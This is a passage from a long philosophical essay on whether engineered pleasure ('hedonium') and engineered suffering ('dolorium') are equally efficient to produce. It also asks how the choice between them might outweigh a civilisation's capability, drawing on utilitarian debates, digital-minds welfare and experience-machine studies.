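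Knutsson adds that dolorium might take fewer resources to build, or be easier to build, even if *H = D*, because both rates leave out the resources needed to produce the hardware and software. In the formula, a design that took more resources to develop would reduce the amount of hedonium without changing *H*. Design would take up a very small share of the resources of a civilisation that ran its hardware for billions of years, but a small group with few resources might be able to build only the easier of the two.

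### What is a unit of pleasure?

Knutsson's main complaint is that nobody has said what the units are. He invents a "fearon" of fear and a "pridon" of pride, and asks whether a joule could produce as many pridons as fearons, which can't be answered until someone decides how much pride counts as one unit.

One possible unit is the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change a person can detect. If a volunteer can distinguish 20 steps between feeling neutral and her worst toothache, and 20 between feeling neutral and her favourite piece of music, then by this measure the toothache is exactly as bad as the music is good. But the steps may differ in size. Someone could also exploit the definition by building a machine that distinguishes a million grades of mild discomfort. By this measure, it would be far worse off than a tortured human, although Knutsson suggests that some people may see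 this as cheating.

He also points out that *H* and *D* measure sums, while Shulman's readers may be thinking of intensity. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a mind conscious for a moment takes 4 units of energy and that a pleasure of intensity *x* takes a further *x*². A pleasure of intensity 2 then gives 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 hedons per unit of energy, and one of intensity 10 gives 10 ÷ 104, or about 0.1. The most efficient hedonium would therefore consist of a very large number of mild pleasures. If mild pains took as much energy as equally mild pleasures, the most efficient dolorium would consist of mild pains, and *H* would equal *D* even if pain could reach intensities that pleasure could not. So *H = D* does not imply that the most intense pleasure takes as much energy to produce as the most intense pain, and anyone who cares mainly about agony would need to know whether it does.

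### Do pleasure and pain lie on one scale?

Subtracting pain from pleasure makes sense only if they are opposite directions on one scale. Many philosophers doubt that even pleasures have anything in common, since lying in the sun feels nothing like drinking a cold beer. Pains also vary, as grief and toothache do. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen proposes that pleasantness is a dimension of experience, as loudness is a dimension of sound. Rain and a symphony sound quite different, yet a listener can say which is louder. Moen objects that defining pleasures as the experiences we want to have gets things backwards, since people want pancakes because pancakes taste good. He reads Bentham as treating pleasure as a separate feeling that accompanies other experiences and varies in intensity, but someone who jams a finger feels a single thing, pain in the finger.

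If Moen is right, it makes sense to call one experience more pleasant than another, but Shulman's comparison also depends on where the neutral point is. Similarly, −10°C and +10°C are equally far from zero only because the Celsius scale puts zero at the freezing point of water. Suppose a joule can produce an experience at either +10 or −10, so *D/H* is 1. If the true neutral point is 5 points lower, these experiences are at +15 and −5, and *D/H* is 1/3. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, notes that for a simple learning agent with rewards from 0 to 1, putting the neutral point at 1 makes nearly every experience count as suffering.

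A mind's choices might locate its neutral point, which could be the level at which it does not care whether it is conscious or unconscious for the next hour, other things being equal. Ratings are less reliable because they depend on what people compare an experience with. In *The importance of context*, healthy volunteers rated a moderately painful stimulus as pleasant when it came as relief from intense pain. *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* reports eight studies with 4,999 participants, in which such comparisons affected people's reactions to bad outcomes more than their reactions to good ones. Relying on uncorrected ratings would therefore tend to produce larger errors about pain than about pleasure.

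Brain scans have not settled whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings lie on one scale. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* found only one region, the superior parietal lobule, whose activity changed linearly from unpleasant to pleasant. Elsewhere, the brain's responses were specific to either positive or negative feelings. Other research has linked the superior parietal lobule to mental number lines, so it may be involved in rating feelings more than in having them. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* describes a meta-analysis that found only weak evidence for either a single system or two separate ones, and favoured a flexible set of regions that handle both kinds of feeling. Even two separate systems would not rule out a single scale, since the skin has different receptors for warmth and cold but both respond to temperature.

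### Is anything better than contentment?

Vinding questions whether the scale has a positive half. He suggests that people may act mainly to get rid of bothersome needs and cravings. On this view, someone who enjoys a meal is enjoying the end of her hunger, and there are no pleasures "on the other side" of perfect contentment. Some followers of Epicurus similarly held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure.

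If they are right, the scale runs from −10 to 0 and *H* is zero. A galaxy of hedonium would be no better than a galaxy of rocks, and adding any dolorium would make the total negative, even for someone with *w* = 1. Contentment would still be worth having for creatures that would otherwise suffer, but there would be no reason to create new minds just to be content.

The evidence on both sides is mostly introspective. Vinding cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many states of unusually intense bliss but denies that pleasure is a positive state. Moen, however, can imagine a pleasant surprise that arrives before he has time to want anything. An Epicurean could say that the surprise relieved a boredom he had not noticed, but that reply makes the Epicurean theory very hard to test, because every pleasure then counts as proof of an earlier discomfort.

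Shulman suspects that people would be less inclined to put extra weight on pain if they had experienced pleasures as strong as hedonium's. Vinding replies that most people have not experienced the worst suffering either. He also argues that people may be biased towards giving pain too little weight. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger believes that evolution left humans with an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on living. Such a bias could make people too willing to believe that life's pleasures make up for its pains. Nobody has measured either bias, so neither justifies adjusting *w*.

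### Could pain matter more if it costs the same?

Tomasik accepts much of Shulman's case for symmetry. He finds that most of what suffering does in a mind has an opposite counterpart in happiness. Pain makes an animal avoid repeating an action and plan how to end the experience, while pleasure makes it repeat the action and plan how to prolong the experience. Stress hormones have no obvious counterpart, but he doubts that they are what makes suffering bad. He thinks someone could build a mind that would willingly endure torture for an immense pleasure, and whose choice reflected what it really felt.

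Tomasik denies that the pleasure would therefore matter as much as the torture. He would not press a button that creates one tortured person and two blissful ones, with torture and bliss of roughly equal strength. For someone who adds up weighted feelings, refusing means that *w* is greater than 2. The galaxy example has four units of pleasure for each unit of pain, so a person with *w* = 3 would refuse to press the button but approve of the galaxy. Tomasik would reject the galaxy too if its dolorium involved extreme torture, because he believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh that.

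The philosopher Toby Ord objects that this substitutes Tomasik's own tastes for those of the people having the experiences, like declaring mushrooms bad for everyone because one person dislikes them. Tomasik asks whose scale Ord means. A calm person may agree to an hour of torture for a long and happy life, but during the torture she may be willing to give up that whole life to make it stop. Tomasik sides with the person in agony. He has suggested that later pleasure can outweigh a pain only if the sufferer would consent, at every moment of the pain, to continue for the sake of the pleasure.

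This rule also gives a natural answer to Ord's objection that it is strange for a slight increase in pain to make it infinitely worse. The threshold is the point at which the sufferer would press "stop". Several readers pointed out, however, that someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it, and a rival rule could treat that preference as decisive. Tomasik replies only that his own rule fits his intuitions better. He concedes that evolution probably shaped those intuitions, but doesn't think that is a reason to abandon them.

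Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that pain is worse for the person who feels it than an equally intense pleasure is good. On his view, an hour at −10 followed by an hour at +10 leaves a person worse off than two hours at 0. This supports a weight above 1 without relying on torture or on the creation of new people.

### What could test the claim

To test whether *H = D*, researchers would have to know which physical processes produce pleasure and pain. They would also need a neutral point, a common unit, and a decision about whether to maximise total feeling or its intensity. Shulman suggests comparing the number of neurons, or their equivalents in hardware, that each feeling involves. Knutsson replies that this comparison works only for a pleasure and a pain of the same size, and that no one has explained how to tell when they match.

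Researchers might use people's choices to match a pleasure with an equally intense pain. If someone who has experienced both is indifferent between having a minute of each and having neither, the two are equal on her own scale, and researchers could compare the energy her brain uses to produce them. This would be easier with digital minds, because engineers could repeat the choice from the same starting state. They would have to check that they had not simply programmed the answer, since, as Tomasik notes, any computer can print a statement that an experience is worth being tortured for.

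Defining units by choices also risks double counting. Someone who cares twice as much about pain will demand a pleasure twice as intense before she accepts the trade. If *D* is measured from her choices, it will be twice as large as on a scale of pure intensity, and multiplying it by *w* = 2 will then count her concern twice.

Without such a unit, ignorance is a poor reason to treat pleasure and pain as equal. Suppose that a galaxy contains equal amounts of hedonium and dolorium, and that *D* is equally likely to be three times *H* or a third of it. If *H* is set at 1, *D* is 3 or 1/3, so the total, *H* − *D*, is −2 or +2/3, which averages −2/3. If *D* is set at 1, *H* is 1/3 or 3, so the total is −2/3 or +2, which averages +2/3. The galaxy is therefore bad on average when pleasure is the fixed unit and good on average when pain is, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer either unit.

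## Why might these choices matter more than how capable a civilisation becomes?

Even if *H* and *D* differ, Shulman expects both to be far higher than the welfare per unit of energy of an ordinary mind. A small amount of hedonium or dolorium could then outweigh everything else a civilisation does, and what the civilisation made would matter more than how much of the universe it controlled. The argument has five premises:

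1. A civilisation's total welfare is *R* × (*s*₁*u*₁ + *s*₂*u*₂ + …). *R* is the energy it controls, each *s* is the share of that energy that goes to one use, and each *u* is the welfare that this use produces per unit of energy.
2. Becoming more capable increases *R*.
3. Whoever controls the energy chooses the shares. They also choose how much each kind of mind feels and whether it feels good or bad, which fixes the size and sign of each *u*.
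4. For hedonium and dolorium, *u* is so much further from zero than for ordinary minds that a small share of either can supply most of the total and decide its sign.
5. Increasing *R* multiplies the total without changing its sign.

The conclusion is that choices about pleasure and suffering do more to decide how good the future is than further gains in capability do.

### What one per cent of the energy can do

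Suppose, with invented figures, that a civilisation controls 1 unit of energy and that ordinary minds would produce 1 unit of welfare from it. Hedonium produces *k* = 1,000 times as much per unit of energy, and gets 1% of the supply. The total is

(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 0.99 + 10 = 10.99

and about 91% of it comes from the 1%. If a different faction gets hold of that 1% and makes equally potent dolorium, the total is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. Doubling the energy turns these totals into 21.98 and −18.02. The civilisation with the dolorium could go on doubling its territory for ever without getting above zero, but it would get there at once by shutting the dolorium down.

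The result depends heavily on *k*:

| *k* | Total with 1% hedonium | Hedonium's part of that total | Total with 1% dolorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 91% | −9.01 |
| 300 | 3.99 | 75% | −2.01 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 9% | +0.89 |

At *k* = 99, the hedonium and the ordinary minds contribute equal welfare, because the ordinary minds have 99 times as much energy. Below that, the ordinary minds contribute more. In general, hedonium with a share *s* of the energy matches everything else when *k* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. A faction with a thousandth of the energy would need a *k* of 999, and one with a millionth would need nearly a million. A commenter on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* doubted for this reason that optimised matter would dominate, arguing that if spacefaring cultures compete to reproduce, they will waste little energy on either hedonium or dolorium.

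People who give suffering extra weight need a much smaller *k* to reach the same conclusion about dolorium. MacAskill's (2025) personal estimate in *Better Futures* is that, allowing for uncertainty about ethics, suffering should count around 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. At a weight of 10, dolorium cancels out the ordinary minds once *k* reaches 9.9.

Choices other than hedonium also affect the total. If the civilisation raised the welfare of its ordinary minds tenfold, perhaps by giving them Pearce's gradients of bliss, they would produce 9.9 units, almost as much as the hedonium.

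### How many lives could the stars support?

The best-known estimates of what a large *R* could support are in *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom counts roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes the energy of each star to be enough for 10^42 computing operations per second, and a human brain to need about 10^17 or fewer. The number of human minds that could run at once is therefore

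10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster prevents about 10^38 lives. Bostrom converts this to about 10^29 lives per second, though dividing exactly gives about 3 × 10^28. For readers who doubt that people can be simulated, he also supposes that each star could support 10^10 biological people. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10^13 lives. He considers Milan Ćirković's estimate of at least 10^46 lives per century too generous because it assumes that a civilisation could make productive use of all the energy now going to waste.

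The figure of 10^42 comes from an unpublished manuscript about hypothetical computers built around stars, and relies on a form of nanotechnology that nobody has built. The calculation also assumes that simulated people are conscious and that simulating their surroundings requires little extra computation. Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that the lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But the civilisation that scored −9.01 could also have provided such conditions.

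Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom calculates that raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A similar calculation can compare speed with the choice of what to make. In the worked example, switching 1% of the energy from ordinary minds to hedonium raises the total from 1 to 10.99. A civilisation with a billion years ahead of it could therefore wait 909 million years, start with 1% hedonium, and still match the total of one that had run ordinary minds from the beginning.

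### Where might a factor of 1,000 come from?

Shulman calls human and animal life "negligible" beside hedonium partly because living brains are inefficient. Ordinary digital minds could avoid this inefficiency by running on the same hardware as hedonium, so hedonium would need a better design to be 1,000 times as efficient as they are.

Suppose an ordinary digital mind averages +1 on the present scale of hedonic tone, and hedonium stays at +10 for the same energy. That gives a factor of 10. Cutting 90% of the mind's machinery without weakening the pleasure gives another factor of 10. Together, these changes bring *k* to 100, just above the level at which a 1% share of hedonium matches everything else. To reach 1,000, the designer would have to cut 99% of the machinery, or produce a pleasure ten times as strong as the top of the human scale without using more energy.

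In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how far such changes could go. They define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Nozick used it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could build something like it, and they describe nine ways to do so.

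Some of these ways rely on digital minds being easy to create and sustain. They need no housing or medicine, and engineers can copy them in moments. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Other ways change what minds feel, by removing boredom and tolerance or by creating pleasures beyond anything a human brain can feel.

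Much of the brain also seems to add little to how conscious someone is. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as sighted people. They also doubt that human-sized minds are the most efficient. If welfare grows more slowly than energy use as minds get bigger, the best use of energy is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few gigantic ones.

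A digital mind might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a human, and so fit thousands of years of experience into a single year. But at moderate speeds, running twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, so the extra speed gives the mind more experience per year but not much more per joule.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom are inconsistent about what a super-beneficiary is. They define it as an individual, but one of the nine ways they list for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries is by becoming very numerous, which doesn't make any one of them better at turning resources into well-being. The distinction matters for what we would owe each mind, but not for the dominance argument, which adds up the welfare from each unit of energy however many minds share it.

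Experts are sceptical that such beings will matter soon. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists. They asked what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%. Some respondents doubted that welfare keeps pace with computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others thought that utilitarians might build such minds on purpose, and that these minds would then account for nearly all welfare. The survey covered only one decade, and it asked about capacity per mind. A mind with 1,000 times a human's capacity might use a million times the energy, so the answers are weak evidence about *k* in the long run.

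Without evidence, someone might average over the possibilities. If there is a 90% chance that *k* is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 10,000, the average is about 1,001, and anyone who maximises expected welfare will act much as if *k* were known to be 1,000. But the result depends on the choice of unit, as it did for *H* and *D*. If hedonium is fixed at 1 instead, ordinary minds are worth either 1 or 0.0001, which averages about 0.9, and hedonium supplies only about 1% of the expected total. There is a stronger case for using ordinary welfare as the unit, since people know what ordinary experience is like and have never felt hedonium. Even with that unit, the argument relies on a made-up 10% probability.

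### Doesn't capability come first?

Capability limits *u* as well as *R*, since a civilisation that never learned to set hedonic tone could make neither hedonium nor dolorium. Reaching other stars also requires capability, and makes an enormous difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. Suppose one civilisation fills them all with ordinary minds, while another stays in the Milky Way and gives 1% of its energy to hedonium. If the unit is the energy of an average galaxy, the first scores 20 billion and the second scores 10.99. Converting the whole Milky Way to hedonium would raise the second score only to 1,000.

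So over the full range of possible civilisations, capability can easily matter more than the choice of what to make. The argument needs a sixth premise, that the civilisations worth comparing will end up with similar resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reason to believe this. They think that if humanity survives, it will probably settle other star systems, and that the earliest settlers could take nearly everything anyone will ever be able to reach. If that is right, most futures in which humanity survives have roughly the same *R* and differ mainly in what people do with it. If most civilisations instead never settle other star systems, doing so still matters more than the choice of what to make, for anyone who expects the result to be good.

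That last condition again raises the question of whether a civilisation's overall value is positive or negative, and more capability can't by itself turn a negative value positive. Animal farming may already be an example. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the tens of billions of animals kept in miserable conditions each year may suffer enough to outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. On this estimate, the world may be no better overall than it was a few centuries ago, even though humanity has become far more capable.

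MacAskill makes a related comparison between surviving and flourishing. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could feasibly be. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. He says these figures are close to his own views. However, the comparison is between complete solutions to both problems, and he admits that flourishing is probably harder to influence. He therefore considers work on the two roughly comparable in value.

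### Why a near-best future is a narrow target

A good future might need much more than the right balance of pleasure and suffering. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may come from several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one very low factor can make the total low even when the others are high. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the 0.03 reduces the product to about 0.02.

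In the paper's simple model, a future's value is the product of independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible score, a near-best future must score at least 90% of that, which fewer than one in 500 do.

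This model supports the idea that choices matter, but it doesn't show that they matter more than capability. The scale of a civilisation could be one of the factors, and a score near zero for scale would reduce the product as much as a score near zero for happiness. No factor can be negative, so the model leaves out dolorium. Getting one factor exactly right would double the expected value, but with five factors that would only raise it to about 0.06.

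Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument applies to views with *linear value*, such as classical utilitarianism, on which each further unit of resources matters as much as the last. On these views, a near-best future has to use almost all of the 20 billion galaxies, because a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. It also has to use them for almost exactly the right thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of energy to produce far more value than nearly all the others. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has designed yet, but the argument requires only a few exceptional designs among an astronomical number of possible ones.

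Many people would reject linear value because of the gambles it justifies. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people live in our solar system with hardly any suffering around them. On a linear view, this utopia is worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. One could avoid this conclusion by holding that value has an upper limit. Whether that makes a near-best future easier to reach depends on what the limit applies to.

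Suppose it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity can then change the total by only a tiny fraction, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice value is linear again.

If the limit instead applies to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough for the common-sense utopia to reach half of it, the result depends on how good and bad combine.

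- **Separately.** Total good and total bad each have their own limit, and the two results are then added. If good and bad count equally, one solar system full of suffering subtracts as much as the common-sense utopia adds. A civilisation that filled every reachable star would contain that much suffering if it devoted just one part in 10^22 of its resources to it. It could then never reach even half of the possible value.
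- **Jointly.** The bad is subtracted from the good before the limit applies. Near-best futures are then much easier to reach, because plenty of happiness makes up for some suffering. But a million galaxies of happiness and a million of suffering would cancel out, and adding one common-sense utopia would make the whole thing a mostly great future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

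If good and bad have separate limits, 1% of hedonium adds little once ordinary minds have brought the good close to its limit, but even a tiny amount of dolorium does great damage. Joint limits also reduce the benefit of hedonium, but at *k* = 1,000, 1% of dolorium still outweighs the ordinary minds, so the total remains negative.

A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A future that misses the target need not be terrible. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might still be wonderful for everyone in it.

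### Who has to accept the argument?

Classical utilitarians would find the conclusion hardest to reject. They add up pleasure and pain without limit, so they must accept it if *k* is large and the sixth premise holds. Bostrom notes that much of the case for caring about astronomical waste also applies to people who value friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they don't give less weight to a person's welfare because many others are happy or because that person lives later.

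Those who hold a *person-affecting view* care mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On the strict version, a galaxy of newly created blissful minds adds no value, so the hedonium in the example is worth 0 rather than 10. Shulman and Bostrom object that the strict version also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Many people therefore prefer an asymmetric version, on which creating a happy life is morally neutral but creating a miserable one is wrong, so they must still count the dolorium.

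Person-affecting views can also make capability more important. Bostrom calculates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But he also sees at least a 1% chance that some of them will live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, and they might then have billions of years of experience with greatly enhanced minds. Someone who cares about those particular people has a strong reason to want technology to advance before they die of old age.

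People who value variety can also resist this conclusion. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a theory, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, on which near-duplicates of a life or experience add less and less value. The paper explains why standard theories favour endless copies. On these theories, an outcome is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off, and only levels of welfare matter, not who has them. Replacing every mind with a copy of the happiest design would raise nearly everyone's welfare, so these theories imply that it would be an improvement. On MacAskill's view, the total value of the copies approaches a limit. If that limit were 1 unit for each kind of bliss, the hedonium in the example would add less than 1 unit instead of 10, and would no longer dominate. Its makers could avoid this limit by designing a great many kinds of bliss,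 which would take more effort but might not take much more energy.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety. *The Reified Referent* reports MacAskill's reply that the theory concerns the pattern of value in the world rather than anyone's experience. It then argues that a pattern perhaps nobody experiences can't matter for its own sake. A hedonist will probably agree, but someone who would find a universe of identical moments a waste will think the objection assumes what it is meant to prove.

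Rejecting hedonism mainly changes what people should make, and has less effect on how much depends on their choice. Shulman and Bostrom note that if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. If it consists in achievement, a digital mind could pursue ever more complex projects without losing interest. Someone who thinks a good life needs several such goods at once may find no way to provide it with few resources, and would expect a much smaller *k*. They could still agree that dolorium is terrible, since most theories of well-being count agony as bad.

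Many people are unsure which of these views is right and would have to decide how much weight to give each. One simple method treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method because it implies that this discovery should have cut the linear view's weight in any ordinary decision to less than a billionth of what it had been. They draw no firm conclusion, but the methods they find more plausible give linear views more influence than bounded ones in choices between good futures.

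## Would a future full of engineered pleasure be a good one?

Hedonists, preference theorists and objective list theorists can agree about most good deeds today because creatures with evolved brains usually want and enjoy health, company and success. They would disagree about the happiness machines that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, which have bliss but no autonomy or growth. A hedonist could want a galaxy full of these machines, while an objective list theorist might see almost no value in it. A preference theorist's view would depend on what the machines want, and if their designer made them want only for the bliss to continue, they would have everything they want.

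Objective list theorists who consider a future of pleasure machines nearly worthless need to explain why, since their lists usually include pleasure. If they add up the goods, a machine with 1,000 units of pleasure and nothing else has more well-being than a composer with 10 units of pleasure and 500 of friendship, knowledge and achievement. To call the machines nearly worthless, they must either give the other goods far more weight than in this example or hold that pleasure is worth little without them. For example, they might multiply the goods together, so that a life with no autonomy would have no value however much pleasure it contained.

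### The case for hedonium

For a hedonist, a civilisation that runs ordinary minds instead of hedonium wastes most of its energy, even if its art and science flourish. The mistake would be easy to overlook because the minds that could have had the missing pleasure would never exist to complain, but a hedonist would still consider it harmful.

Many people dislike this conclusion, but a hedonist can reply that they are judging states they have never felt. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote two people who claimed to have felt something closer to such states. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said of his epileptic experiences that a few seconds of such bliss were worth ten years of life, perhaps all of it. If "a few seconds" means five, he valued each second of bliss at more than 60 million ordinary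 seconds. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating, but they add that other kinds of mind might feel far more than human brains could.

We have never experienced hedonium, so we have good reason to distrust our guesses about how pleasant it would be. This is a weaker reply to objective list theorists, who can accept that the machines feel better than anyone in history and still think their lives are empty. Trying hedonium might not settle the matter either, because someone in overwhelming bliss may be unable to think about anything else, including what she has lost.

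### A proposal on a loop

The EA Forum essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that people who picture a future full of pleasure usually imagine happy lives, but that pleasure could be produced without them. In its main example, engineers simulate the state of mind of a man about to propose to his girlfriend, then his experience of hearing her say yes, and repeat this moment over and over. The loop probably produces much more joy for the same computing power than simulating the whole relationship each time.

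A civilisation trying to maximise total pleasure may also do without friendship, because simulating it takes more computing power. In a simulated village of 1,000 people who all know one another, each person needs a mental picture of the 999 others, or 999,000 pictures in total. A thousand solitary Robinson Crusoes need to picture only trees, rocks and other simple things. Even if company made each villager happier, the same computing power might support so many more Crusoes that their total pleasure would be greater. The essay compares this to the online game World of Warcraft, which slows down when too many players gather in one place.

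Bostrom estimates how many lives the Virgo Supercluster could support. The essay notes that he treats creating as many worthwhile lives as possible as much the same as maximising well-being. But for a hedonist with advanced technology, the best use of the supercluster's energy might be to produce pleasure without creating any lives.

According to the essay, anyone who would reject the loop if it were possible already thinks that something besides pleasure matters. Someone might object that the loop is impossible because pleasure requires consciousness, which in turn requires memory, plans and a sense of time, so maximising pleasure would produce something like lives after all. But the essay's point holds even if the loop is impossible. Similarly, suppose an economist believes that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but agrees that it would not be worth increasing if it stopped making people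 better off. She has conceded that GDP matters only because of its link to welfare, even if that link never breaks.

A hedonist can refuse to make the concession. The man in the loop doesn't remember earlier runs, so his joy is as fresh the millionth time as the first, and only people watching from outside find it tedious. The essay calls this position conceivable but absurd. Another test case in the essay is a universe filled with copies of one excitable butterfly's experience of drinking nectar from a marigold.

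One compromise is to count pleasure only when it is part of something reasonably like a human life. The essay accepts that this would remove its worry, but asks why a life should be necessary if pleasure is the only good. Whatever makes a life necessary may itself be a good besides pleasure. If a life requires beliefs and desires, the compromise might also exclude the pleasures of some animals.

### Do copies count?

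A galaxy of identical hedonium cubes would repeat one experience across space, much as the loop repeats one over time. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a future of identical lives, each optimised for well-being, could lose almost all its value if diversity matters. Under MacAskill's saturation view, the combined value of copies of any one blissful design would be limited.

A separate question is whether two computers running the same experience produce two experiences or one. If they produce one, a galaxy of identical cubes contains no more pleasure than a single cube. But then running a second copy of a torture would add no suffering if the first was already running. That seems a lot to accept for the sake of an argument against hedonium. It is easier to grant that each copy has its own experience and argue that repetition makes the whole less valuable.

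Even then, the discount for repetition is hard to apply to pain. If it applied to agony, torturing a million identical victims would be only slightly worse than torturing one, and the total badness would have a limit. If it applied only to pleasure, a galaxy of identical bliss could not make up for a galaxy of identical agony, so the view would become strongly suffering-focused at large scales. People who find the repeated butterfly worthless may well think that each repeated agony is as bad as the last, but they would then need to explain why variety matters for pleasure and not for pain.

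Anyone who values variety must also decide how different two experiences have to be to count as distinct. If a moment of bliss has 100 independent details, each with two versions, a designer can produce 2^100, or about 10^30, different moments. If each one counts as new, variety is easy to achieve, and hedonium is almost as valuable as it would be if variety didn't matter. A stricter standard, such as a different kind of life with its own history, would rule out a cube of hedonium and take much more machinery to meet.

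### Would people choose the experience machine?

The best-known argument against hedonism concerns a single person's life. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines scientists who can float you in a tank and give you any experiences you choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You select two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While inside, you believe it is all real. If only experience mattered, Nozick argues, there would be no reason to refuse.

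Nozick thinks we would refuse the machine because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he denies that someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. He also objects that the machine confines us to a world people have made. In a 1989 version, he made the choice permanent and asked what parents would wish for their children. Few would want a child to have a happy life in which critics, friends and spouse were all secretly pretending.

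The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reads Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation of why people refuse to enter the machine, which is that they care about reality because it is valuable in itself. Experimenters have looked for other explanations, particularly *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking American undergraduates to imagine they were already in a machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, first-year marketing and philosophy students answered either Nozick's original question or one about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences, and must now choose permanently between life inside it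 and life outside. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, recruited people online and told them that Boris would be equally happy either way. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared people's responses to a machine with their responses to a pill.

| Experiment | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's question | Own real life, or any experiences in the machine | 13 of 79 (16%) |
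| Weijers, Boris | Reality, or a much more enjoyable life in the machine | 42 of 77 (55%) |
| De Brigard, prison | Stay in the machine, or leave for a real maximum-security prison | 21 of 24 (87.5%) |
| De Brigard, Monaco | Stay in the machine, or leave to be a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | Ordinary life, or the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven, pill | Ordinary life, or an experience pill | 53% |
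| Rowland, Boris | Reality, or an equally happy life in the machine | 8 of 81 (10%) |

The Monaco result is better evidence of status quo bias than the prison result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the prison result because only 13% chose reality, but people without the bias would also avoid a maximum-security prison. In the Monaco version, real life was very pleasant, and half of the participants still stayed in the machine. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's questions treated relationships differently from Nozick's, so even this choice may not be irrational, as people may have stayed because they did not want to lose everyone they knew.

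Weijers's two results differ by 39 percentage points, but the questions differ in several ways. Students were choosing for someone else, ignoring his family's needs, and comparing reality with a life that had already proved more enjoyable. An earlier trial in 2011 gives a better estimate of how much Boris's history matters. When he had only been offered a place in a machine, 45 of 93 students (48%) thought he should accept. When he had already spent half his life in one, 75 of 124 (60%) did. The 12-point difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, so the full effect could be larger.

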